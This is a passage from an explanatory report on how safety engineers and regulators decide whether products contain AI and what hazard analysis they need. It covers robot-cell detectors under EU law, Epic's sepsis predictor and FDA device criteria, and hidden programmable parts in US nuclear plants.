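But under the narrower reading, the compulsory check would apply to almost nothing a careful manufacturer would sell, because the IET and ISO/IEC TR 5469 already steer manufacturers away from online learning in safety functions. One reason for replacing the older machinery law was doubt about whether manufacturers could fully assess machine learning before sale, and that doubt applies to frozen networks too. The broad reading therefore fits the law's purpose better, although the narrow one is closer to its wording. Until a court or official guidance settles the question, the builder would be wise to plan for a check by a notified body.

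The dispute may not affect whether the network is high-risk under the AI Act. The Commission's draft treats safety components listed in the Machinery Regulation's first annex as high-risk even where the manufacturer may use harmonised standards instead of an outside assessment. If the frozen network belongs in Part B of that annex, it is still high-risk, and the dispute affects only who has to check it. The network isn't high-risk if it belongs in neither part.

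The two laws could classify the same sensor differently. Suppose the reflection sensor takes new readings every night and refits k. Its behaviour then changes by itself, using a method that is technically machine learning, so it matches "self-evolving" better than the frozen network does. But it still has only one fitted number, so it may be too simple to count as an AI system under the AI Act.

### What the risk assessment must cover

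The Machinery Regulation sets health and safety requirements for the robot cell whichever detector the builder chooses. The EU has not yet written the additional requirements for high-risk AI. The July amendment requires the Commission to add them to the regulation's third annex and to reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those include risk management, technical documentation, the quality of training and test data, quality management and monitoring after sale. According to the amendment's preamble, they address the risks of bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, attacks, and lack of transparency.

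For the camera network, this would mean checking what the training pictures leave out, such as people partly hidden by crates, and watching for more missed detections after sale.

Standards bodies are also revising ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machine risks. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, reports that the draft's section on risk assessment covers "unintended, self-developing behaviour of AI". That would prompt a team to ask how the nightly refit could change the threshold. It would help less with a frozen network, because the network's gaps already exist at the time of sale.

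The requirements in the July amendment will apply only to high-risk AI systems. If the fitted threshold isn't an AI system, they won't require the builder to examine the 60 readings.

### The results side by side

This table assumes that all three detectors are fixed before sale:

| Question | Light curtain | Fitted threshold | Camera network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system under the AI Act? | No | Probably not | Yes |
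| Does it match the definition of a safety component? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it have "self-evolving behaviour"? | No | Probably not | Disputed |
| Does machine learning make a notified body compulsory? | No | Probably not | Yes, on the broad reading |
| Is it high-risk under the AI Act? | No | Probably not | Yes, if it is in the Machinery Regulation's first annex |
| Does its behaviour depend on a sample of data? | No | Yes | Yes |
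| Can it miss someone although nothing has broken? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The light curtain and the fitted threshold are safety components in the ordinary sense, but the high-risk category covers only AI systems. The light curtain's last entry is "yes" because it detects people only while they cross the beams. If a technician is already inside the fence when a colleague restarts the robot, the curtain won't stop the robot.

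### The rules in force in December 2026

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's definition of an AI system |
| 27 July 2026 | The clarified definition of a safety component, and the new treatment of machinery |
| Up to 19 January 2027 | The old Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products, and the deadline for equivalent machinery requirements to apply |

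A robot cell placed on the market in December 2026 must therefore comply with the old directive. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers can at no point choose between the two laws. An industry position paper, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), had asked for more time, partly because companies might interpret the new provisions differently. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, which describes the law after the July amendment, still gives the January date.

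That amendment moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, the part of the AI Act's product list where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. Previously, a camera system that detects people could have been directly subject to both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act still determines whether the system is high-risk, but the requirements will come through the Machinery Regulation. KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety standards, says on its page *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change was proposed at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

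Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that it leaves workers' protections uncertain until 2028. In their hypothetical example, a forklift's AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes, so the emergency brake does not engage. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in other products also start in August 2028. Those requirements are already written, while the machinery ones depend on the Commission adopting further legislation, which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. Ståhl and Romani also fear that any further narrowing of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. The July wording doesn't exclude it, since such a brake is meant to prevent injury and its failure would endanger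 people.

In the meantime, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the new machinery requirements on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had come out and that the rest were still in development.

The guidelines on high-risk classification are also unfinished. The Commission consulted on its draft from 19 May to 23 June 2026, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The newsletter *EU AI Regulation Decoded* gave the end of 2026 as the target for the final version. The 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system remain current, and the Commission's *AI Act* page still directed readers to them in October.

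### A detector that isn't AI but has a data problem

Suppose the builder's lawyer correctly concludes that the fitted threshold isn't an AI system. The 60 readings lie almost exactly on the curve, but the colleague wore pale overalls for every reading, and some of the customer's staff wear dark blue ones that reflect a quarter as much light.

For someone in dark overalls, the reflection has a strength of 100/d² instead of 400/d², so it reaches the threshold of 100 units at 1 metre instead of 2. From there, at a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, the person reaches the robot in about 0.6 seconds, while the arm is still moving. The sensor works as designed, and the program correctly compares every reading with 100.

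If clothing reflects r times as much light as the pale overalls, the robot begins stopping when the wearer is 2√r metres away. A walker covers 1.6 metres during the 1-second stop, so the detector is unsafe for anyone whose clothing reflects less than 64% as much light as the overalls. More readings of the same colleague would make k more precise but would not reveal this limit.

The builder can reduce the threshold to 25 units so that the sensor detects the dark overalls at 2 metres. But people in pale overalls will then stop the robot from 4 metres away, perhaps whenever they walk past the cell. Another type of sensor may be better than either threshold.

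A conventional HAZOP could find the problem by asking what might make a person seem too far away. Asking which people and clothes are missing from the data, a question from AI-specific analysis, leads to it more directly. That question is useful whether or not the law counts the sensor as AI, because the threshold came from a sample.

### Would this turn ordinary statistics into AI?

Machine builders could object that this reasoning would extend to any number fitted to data. Engineers were estimating friction coefficients, sensor corrections and braking times from samples long before anyone called this machine learning, and most of these constants would score at least one point on the Navy's AI Type test. If they all counted as AI, a modest machine might have dozens of AI functions, and its safety team would have less time for the camera network. Existing methods for calibrating instruments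 also already consider the range of conditions.

Lawmakers raised a similar concern in the preamble to the July amendment, warning that the old definition of a safety component could make more systems high-risk than the risks justified. Including too many systems is expensive because it brings documentation, assessments and possible fines. The AI Act therefore needs a boundary that companies and courts can apply, even if some borderline systems are classified oddly.

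The objection is a good reason not to call the fitted threshold AI, but the problem with the overalls remains. A hazard analysis can cover the data whether or not the function is called AI, and the effort can depend on the function. For one fitted number, the builder needs only an afternoon to measure the reflection from the darkest clothing on site. The camera network needs far more work, because nobody can derive a formula like 2√r for the people it will miss. The technology classes reflect a similar distinction, because existing methods are enough to assure the threshold but probably not the network.

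The safety file should therefore record the legal and engineering conclusions separately. For the reflection sensor, the legal entry might read "probably not an AI system under the AI Act", with the date and the version of the guidelines. The engineering entry would record that the threshold comes from 60 readings of one person in pale overalls and that the builder still has to test it with dark clothing.

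## A sepsis predictor inside hospital record software

Unlike the robot builder, who chose a detector and knew where its 60 readings came from, a hospital may acquire an AI function without choosing it, as one feature of software bought for another purpose. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, comes with an electronic health record system from the US company Epic Systems. Hospitals buy the system to hold notes, orders and test results. The model uses those records to warn staff about patients who may be developing sepsis.

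### From a patient's record to an alert

In sepsis, the body's extreme response to infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research that associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality, so an early warning could save lives.

Epic released the first version in 2018. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each item from the record by a weight, adds the results to get a total z, and converts the total into a risk:

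risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose, with invented weights, that a patient's total is −3, which gives a risk of 5%. If a fast pulse and low blood pressure each add 1, the total rises to −1 and the risk to 27%. Epic based the real model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports.

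The software calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for each patient in the emergency department or on a ward. If the score reaches the hospital's threshold, the software alerts a nurse or doctor, who decides what to do.

The predictor gives no drugs, so it can hurt patients only through what staff do or fail to do. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes two kinds of error that come from automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. In an error of commission, someone follows bad advice. For example, a doctor might give antibiotics after a false alert and stop looking for the real illness. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because no prompt appeared. False alerts can also lead staff to dismiss correct ones.

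### The 2021 validation

Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model before Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it independently. They compared its scores with later diagnoses in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Counting a score of 6 or more as an alert, their figures give this table:

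| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and about one alert in eight was correct. It was right for 80% of hospital stays, but a program that never raised an alert would have been right for 93%.

A better measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic's own fact sheet listed 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review).

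Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise about when the illness began. That timing matters because a warning is useful only if it comes before the illness begins.

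An alert also has to come before the doctor suspects sepsis. The model found just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. The first version used antibiotics as an input, so if a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered them at 2 p.m., the score could rise at 2.15 and produce an alert that was correct but too late to help. The model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

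### The second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are many small sets of yes-or-no questions, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures from Epic in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

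That study covered 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model. The second version outperformed the first at every site. To compare sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Patients with an alert who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count |
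|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The last column matters to a safety officer. The model's scores are unreliable during a patient's first hour until a blood count comes back, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and discarded them. They then excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour. If the model caught 60% of the remaining sepsis patients at Michigan, it caught only about 42% of all sepsis patients there.

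The results also look better when calculated per hospital stay than per score. A typical Michigan patient received 93 scores, and one high score before sepsis began was enough to count the case as caught. When the researchers checked whether each score correctly predicted sepsis in the next four hours, sensitivity at Michigan fell from 60% to 25%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, from June 2026, found a similar gap, with an AUC of 0.86 per stay but 0.62 per prediction. It also reported about 24 false alerts for every true one.

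Wong and Currey's team counted a case as sepsis only if the patient eventually received antibiotics and had a body fluid, such as blood, cultured. If everyone missed a patient's sepsis and the model gave no alert, the study would count the lack of an alert as correct. The study therefore can't measure the error of omission that a hazard analysis most needs to examine. The researchers acknowledge that their definition leaves out untreated cases.

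The study didn't measure deaths either. Some encouraging evidence comes from another Epic predictor, the Deterioration Index. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study of a hospital alert that automatically called the rapid response team. Mortality was lower with the automatic calls, though an association doesn't prove that the calls caused the difference. Leaving a good predictor switched off may also lead to deaths.

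### What belongs in the hazard log

A hazard log is a running list of a system's hazards and the measures against them. For hospital record software, the obvious entries are a result filed under the wrong patient, an allergy missing from a patient's record and a server failure. A safety officer could write all of these entries without mentioning the sepsis predictor.

Staff are still supposed to look for sepsis themselves, and if they do so as carefully as they did before the hospital had a predictor, a missed alert only returns the patient to the old standard of care. This is the best argument for leaving the predictor out of the hazard analysis, but it fails if staff look less carefully. Suppose they would recognise 80 of every 100 sepsis cases early without help, and the predictor correctly flags 42. If staff act on every correct alert and still recognise 80% of the other 58 cases, they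 catch 88 in total. If they come to rely on the predictor to alert them and recognise only 60% of the others, they catch 77, fewer than the 80 they would catch without it. The 80% and 60% are invented, and a hospital would have to observe its own staff to find the real figures.

The log should therefore cover the predictor and the work around it. The University of York notes that an analysis of only the technology and its main task can differ greatly from one that also includes the clinical pathway. Here, the pathway includes how quickly the laboratory returns a blood count and who answers alerts at night.

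ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, provides a useful way to write the entries. It separates a hazard from the hazardous situation that exposes someone to it and from the harm that may follow. BS/AAMI 34971, a 2023 guide to applying the standard to machine learning, keeps this process and adds prompts about matters such as data quality, bias and overtrust. Harrison, Despotou and Arvanitis (2022), in *Hazards for the Implementation and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, use the standard's terms for a general table of AI hazards in British healthcare. One row goes from an incorrect result to an incorrect treatment plan, but then gives the harm as "incorrect diagnosis", which isn't an injury. A hospital needs more specific entries, such as these:

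| Hazard | Hazardous situation | Possible harm | Causes to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert for a patient with sepsis | A nurse takes the silence as reassurance and delays a check | Organ failure or death | No blood count yet; a threshold copied from another hospital |
| Alert for a patient without sepsis | A doctor treats for sepsis and stops looking for another cause | Drug reaction, or late treatment of the real illness | Training labels based on billing codes |
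| Many false alerts | A nurse dismisses a correct alert with the rest | Organ failure or death | A change in the mix of patients |
| Repeat alerts silenced for 8 hours | A patient gets worse after staff dismiss the first alert | Organ failure or death | An ordinary design choice, with or without AI |

The last row comes from a way to reduce the number of alerts. Wong and Currey's team simulated silencing alerts for 8 hours after each one and found that this greatly reduced the total. The team recommends silencing strategies, but a hospital that adopts one needs another way to notice patients who deteriorate while alerts are silenced.

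In England, the standard DCB0129 applies to makers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use it. The maker must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The hospital must assess the risks of its own deployment and, under NHS guidance, should also check that the maker complies with DCB0129. The maker's safety documents can't replace the hospital's own assessment, because the maker doesn't control the hospital's laboratory or staffing.

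The current versions, DCB0129 4.2 and DCB0160 3.2, date from 2018. In *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, NHS England acknowledges that they "do not adequately address" the new risks of AI and other recent technologies. A hospital could follow both and still record nothing about training data. Health bodies must "have regard to" the standards, and NHS England expects to use stronger legal powers for future revisions. Its consultation on the changes closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

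### When an update switches the predictor on

According to NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards*, DCB0160 covers a "new or modified" health IT system. A minister's letter quoted in Digital Health News' *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* includes version upgrades. A hospital should therefore reopen the hazard log when an update turns on a sepsis predictor, even if it has used the same record system for ten years. Its staff must first notice the feature, which depends on what the supplier discloses.

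An update that replaces one model with another is easier to miss. At all four health systems in the 2026 study, the second version, a different kind of model, replaced the first with no other change to clinical workflow. The old model's threshold may also be wrong for the new one. The 2021 study counted scores of 6 or more as alerts, while the second version needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan to catch 60% of cases. If an update left the threshold at 6, the new model would raise far more alerts than at 14.

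The change of method could also invalidate an earlier finding that no AI was present. A safety officer might have classed the first version as ordinary statistics because it was a regression with fixed weights. That label would have been accurate, but it would not have justified skipping questions about the data, given the problem with antibiotics. The label no longer applied once the hospital installed boosted trees trained on its own patients.

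Local training also gives the hospital part of the maker's job. The hospital has to choose which past patients to use and check whether their records include sepsis that began on the wards, which the 2026 study suggests is harder to predict than sepsis present on arrival. A hospital that skips local training can't rely on that study, because all four of its sites had done it.

The researchers would have liked to run both versions silently, calculating scores without showing alerts, but the four health systems already depended on alerts for patient care. A hospital that is switching on its first predictor can run it silently for a few months and compare the scores with what happened to the patients. Michigan's four months of data in the study included 1,345 sepsis cases. A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to alerts, so the hospital also needs to watch what happens after they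 go live.

Performance can change later without any update. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives data drift as one possible reason, since the mix of patients had changed. It also points out that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of staff or beds.

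### When decision software is a medical device

A safety officer in the United States might look for a quicker answer in the FDA's rules. Software that supports clinical decisions isn't a device if it meets all four of these legal criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or signals or patterns from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
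3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

The FDA's guidance of 29 January 2026 gives the agency's non-binding interpretation of these criteria. In a March 2026 presentation of the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA staff gave an example that closely matches Epic's predictor. Software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a professional is a device function. It fails the third criterion because it gives a specific diagnostic output, and the fourth because the decision is urgent.

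A product that only displays a risk score may still have to meet the FDA's device requirements. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce them for some software that gives a single score, but only if the software meets the other three criteria. A score for the long-term risk of heart disease can qualify, because a doctor has time to examine the reasons behind it. In its guidance, the FDA treats a prediction of a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours as a device function. FDA staff added that not every 24-hour prediction fails the criteria, so some cases will need individual judgement.

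The record system around the predictor has a different status. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) states that US law excludes software intended to serve as electronic patient records from the definition of a device. But the FDA assesses each software function, and one product can contain both device and non-device functions. A hospital could therefore correctly write "the record system is not a medical device" and wrongly apply that to everything inside it.

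None of the four criteria depends on whether the software uses AI. A hand-written rule that triggers a sepsis alarm is also a device function, while a large language model that suggests treatments and adequately shows the reasons for them may not be. Like the EU's definition of AI, this legal classification doesn't determine what the hazard analysis should cover.

### Absence from the FDA's list

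The FDA also publishes a list of AI-enabled devices, which an officer might search for the name of the record system. The list contained about 1,450 devices in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) put the number at over 1,600 in September.

The FDA's method for compiling it, described in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, limits what a search can prove. The list includes only devices that the FDA has authorised for sale. The agency finds them mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and device classifications, and it warns that the list isn't comprehensive. An AI function could be missing for any of these reasons:

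- It isn't legally a device, or the FDA has chosen not to enforce the requirements.
- It is a device, but the supplier has not obtained authorisation.
- The FDA has authorised it, but the public summary calls it something like a "statistical risk model".
- The FDA authorised it too recently for the latest update.

Absence is therefore weak evidence about whether a product contains AI, but it is a good reason to ask the supplier whether the function has FDA authorisation and, if not, why the supplier believes it doesn't need any.

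In May 2026, Bayesian Health announced that its product was the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive FDA clearance, according to Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*. If that is right, and if "continuous" includes a score recalculated every 15 minutes, Epic's predictor, which hundreds of hospitals were using, had no such clearance at the time.

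A place on the list is better evidence, because a listed device has met the FDA's requirements for sale, including a review of safety and effectiveness. But Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only three of those devices to studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. A supplier can also make certain changes to an authorised device without a new submission, if the FDA has already reviewed them in a "predetermined change control plan". A hospital with a listed predictor would still need to choose a threshold using data from its own patients, and to check it again after an update.

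## Nuclear plant components: AI the buyer does not know about

A hospital that gets a sepsis predictor with its record software can usually find the feature in the supplier's documents, but the makers of smaller parts may not mention what is inside them. American nuclear plants had this problem with ordinary software when parts that engineers thought were plain hardware turned out to contain programmable chips. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned about such parts in Regulatory Issue Summary 2016-05, *Embedded Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems* (2016). None of them contained AI, but an AI function could go unnoticed in the same ways.

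### A relay that changed without notice

A timing relay is a switch that acts a set time after it gains or loses power. Allen-Bradley made one, the 700-RTC, for general industry. AZZ/NLI, a company in Texas, bought these relays, tested them and resold them to nuclear plants for safety-related use. The nuclear industry calls this "commercial-grade dedication".

AZZ/NLI later had to file a defect notice, *Report of potential 10CFR Part 21, Allen Bradley Timing Relay Model 700RTC* (2016). In 2009 or 2010, Allen-Bradley had replaced an obsolete chip in the relay with a complex programmable logic device, a chip whose logic is written much like software. Allen-Bradley published no notice of the change and kept the same part number. The relay looked the same from the outside, and its data sheet still listed it as "solid state", which AZZ/NLI took to mean it contained no digital devices.

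AZZ/NLI's routine tests could not reveal the chip because they checked only what the relay did. Testers measured its size, insulation and switching voltages, and checked whether its delay could be set anywhere from 2 to 120 seconds. The company found the chip by looking inside a relay, and by April 2015 it knew enough to conclude that it had to report the change. The NRC's *Potentially Unqualified Component in Certain Allen Bradley Timing Relays* (2015) lists ten US plants that might have the new version. AZZ/NLI's delivery table includes an eleventh, Grand Gulf.

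In further tests, one set of the relay's contacts chattered, opening and closing rapidly, when testers put electrical interference between 2.6 and 20.3 megahertz on its power lines. Looping the power lines three times through a ferrite core stopped the chatter. AZZ/NLI also checked the chip's logic and found it satisfactory. But the company could not say whether the relays had endangered anyone, because it did not know where the plants had installed them.

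The Brunswick plant in North Carolina had trouble with the same model in March 2015, according to a timeline in Cain (2016), *ACRS Briefing*. During a simulated loss of outside power, the breaker that should have connected an emergency diesel generator to the plant failed to close. The plant fitted new 700-RTC relays, and the generator passed the next day. As a precaution, staff also replaced a relay on another generator, whose breaker then tried to close four times before it succeeded. They tested all nine 700-RTC relays in stock, and every one chattered, so the replacement relay had probably caused the second generator's fault.

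### One cause, two failed safety systems

The NRC's 2016 warning cites an older event at Beaver Valley Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, not the relay. Staff there knew that the plant's new timers were digital but did not examine what that changed.

If a nuclear plant loses normal power, its diesel generators start, and a "load sequencer" connects the safety equipment in steps so that the generators don't take the whole load at once. At Beaver Valley, this took six steps over a minute. The plant had two sequencers, one for each of two redundant sets of equipment, with eight timers in each. In November 1990, the plant replaced the original electromechanical timers, which didn't reliably keep their settings, with microprocessor-based ones. The new timers passed their first tests.

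On 4 November 1993, one sequencer failed a routine test. Engineers bench-tested the suspect relays and found nothing wrong. They replaced two relays anyway, and the sequencer passed the next day. On 6 November, the other sequencer failed its own test. The NRC sent a team, which traced the failures to voltage spikes that the coils of nearby relays produced whenever the relays switched off (NRC, 1993). These spikes could lock up the microprocessors in the timers. If both sequencers had failed during an accident with a loss of normal power, the emergency cooling would not have started automatically. Operators could have started it by hand, but for some accidents that might not have been enough.

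The inspectors noted that engineers already knew in 1990 that microprocessors were sensitive to voltage disturbances, but the plant's specification for the new timers didn't cover the spikes in that cabinet. The repair used diodes to suppress the spikes, but these also slowed some relays, so a pump started at the wrong step until engineers changed the logic again.

Having two sequencers protects a plant only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Suppose (with invented numbers) that each fails on a fraction p of demands, and that a fraction β of those failures comes from a cause that disables both. The chance that both fail is then roughly

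βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If two components each fail on 1 demand in 100 (p = 0.01) and share no causes of failure, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000. If a tenth of each component's failures have a shared cause, both fail on about 1 demand in 925. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared failures, which engineers call common cause failures.

The NRC's other example involved equipment outside the safety systems. At Browns Ferry Unit 3 in August 2006, operators shut down the reactor by hand after losing both recirculation pumps. Heavy traffic on the plant's computer network had made the pumps' controllers malfunction, and the likely source was a faulty controller for water-treatment equipment on the same network. Nobody could have listed that failure when the plant started up in 1977, because the technology of the time could not fail that way. The NRC held that the plant should have considered it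 when adding the network and the controller.

### What the NRC told buyers to do

The NRC defined an embedded digital device as a component that needs software, firmware or programmable logic and sits inside equipment to carry out a safety function. It gave pumps, breakers, valve actuators and time-delay relays as examples of equipment that may contain one. It refused to treat even the simplest of these devices as pure hardware.

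Its main advice was that plants' purchasing specifications should require vendors to identify any embedded digital devices and document their quality. Plants should set this requirement early, before the design depends on a particular product. If nobody can show that a device is free of defects, the plant may need diversity, which means using different technology in the redundant equipment so that one defect can't disable all of it.

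The NRC also warned that a program can match its specification exactly, pass extensive testing and still fail in a situation that the specification's writers never considered. Such a failure resembles a performance insufficiency.

The summary went through two rounds of public comment, in 2013 and 2014. According to NRC slides on the draft, commenters objected that similar equipment had worked well in other industries around the world, and asked how much testing would be enough. The NRC accepted that a good record elsewhere could help justify a product. But Beaver Valley could have learned little from a good record in factories about the voltage spikes in its own cabinet. The question about testing had no numerical answer, and the final text "requires no specific action or written response", because the NRC considered that existing rules already obliged plants to identify these devices. The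 NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries* marks some other documents from 2016 as withdrawn, but not this one.

### How far the precedent carries over to AI

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) from Adelard, a safety consultancy. Adelard recommends analysing the whole system around an AI component before analysing the component itself. A plant operator can do this only if it knows the AI component is there.

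Much of what happened with the relays could happen again with AI. A maker might replace an obsolete signal-processing routine with a small trained network, keep the part number and consider the change too minor to announce. The new product would pass the old functional tests, since the maker would have designed it to, and the plant would probably fit it in both sets of redundant equipment.

Shared failures could also be worse with AI. If two channels run identical copies of a frozen network and receive similar inputs, they will usually make the same mistake at the same time. For these errors, β is close to 1, and the second channel adds almost no protection. Buying the second channel from another maker helps, unless both makers started from the same pre-trained model. Adelard notes that developers sometimes build on a model from an outside provider.

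The relay precedent is less useful for detecting AI. A trained person could open the relay and recognise the new chip. A trained model is a set of numbers in memory, so a circuit board that runs one may look the same as a board that runs ordinary code. A software update might also add the model after the plant has inspected the hardware.

The relay case is also a weaker guide to what happens after detection. AZZ/NLI could verify the relay's chip, and only one version of its firmware had ever been released. Adelard considers it currently infeasible for an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software, except in the simplest applications. A plant that discovers a trained model in its spares may therefore have no fix equivalent to the ferrite core, and might have to add independent protection or remove the part.

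The NRC's definition also covers only devices that carry out safety functions, and this gap matters more for AI. Adelard gives the example of AI that only logs data or diagnoses faults. Such a tool can't trip a reactor, but an operator may rely on its diagnosis when deciding what to do, as with the hydrogen forecast.

### What can support a finding that no AI is present

Suppose a plant is buying controllers for the motors of two redundant cooling pumps. Each controller stops its motor when the motor is about to overheat, and the data sheet calls this "adaptive thermal protection". That term could refer to a standard heating formula or to a neural network trained on temperature records from factory motors. If those factories were all cool, the network might wrongly predict that both motors will overheat in a hot pump room and stop both pumps when the reactor needs them.

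The cheapest evidence is a declaration from the supplier. The plant should avoid asking only "Does the product contain AI?", because the answer depends on the definition. Adelard's account of AI runs from linear regression and expert systems to large language models, and few sales departments would stretch it so far. More specific questions leave less room for an honest mistake:

- Did anyone set any of the product's behaviour by fitting it to data, whatever the method is called?
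- Which parts came from other companies, and how did those companies answer this question?
- Can the behaviour change after delivery, through updates or learning?
- Did a language model write any of the code or the tests?
- Which hardware and software versions do these answers cover?

Even an honest supplier can be wrong about what a component contains. AZZ/NLI sold the relays in good faith and would have declared that they contained no programmable chip.

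Contract terms can keep a declaration up to date. The plant can require the supplier to report any internal change, even one that doesn't change the part number, and to require the same of its own suppliers. This works best for a large order or a custom product. A company that makes relays for thousands of factories has little reason to accept special terms for a buyer who wants twenty. Contract terms also don't detect changes. If the supplier unknowingly breaks them, the plant can complain, but possibly only after the controller has been in service for years.

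A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. The two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can now record trained models and datasets, and people often call a list that includes them an AI bill of materials. For the motor controller, a useful entry would name the model, its version, its maker and the temperature records used to train it. Automated tools can fill in part of the list by searching for known machine-learning libraries.

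A search for machine-learning libraries would miss a small model that doesn't need one. A network with 4 inputs, 16 hidden units and 1 output has only 97 adjustable numbers, which a programmer can paste into ordinary code as a table. An empty field for models could mean that the supplier looked and found none or that nobody filled it in, so the plant should ask for an explicit "none" and the name of the person who checked.

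Design review goes further, because the plant's engineers can ask how each function works and where its numbers came from. Adelard points out that engineers can't trace a requirement through to the workings of a trained model. A missing trace is therefore a clue that the function relies on one. The function is probably conventional if the supplier's engineer can point to the heating formula and derive its constants from the motor's copper and mass, but not if she can only point to a table of 97 numbers and a folder of temperature records. But the review depends on the supplier, which may refuse to show its code or may no longer employ anyone who understands it.

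Checking the code alone reveals little, as with the delivery robots' image recogniser. Adelard notes that static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can rule out run-time errors in an AI algorithm's code. Ruling out those errors wouldn't show whether the 97 numbers suit a hot room.

Engineers can inspect a unit without relying on the supplier's word. They can open it, identify its processor, extract the firmware if it isn't encrypted, and look for large blocks of unexplained numbers. They can also vary the inputs and check whether the trip point follows the published formula. Inspection revealed the relay's chip when the paperwork had not. However, the findings apply only to the units inspected, and a neural network's numbers can look just like a calibration table. If the controller sends its readings to a model on a remote server, the firmware will contain no model, though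 the network connection should prompt engineers to ask whether there is a remote one.

Combining these kinds of evidence helps most when their errors are unrelated. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of such controllers contain a trained model, and that a declaration reveals four in five of them with no false alarms. After a clean declaration, the chance of a hidden model falls to about 2.2%. An equally good independent inspection that also finds nothing would reduce it to about 0.4%. But if the supplier's bill of materials comes from the same database as the declaration, it will repeat any omission, and the chance will stay near 2.2%.

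### What audits of AI inventories measure

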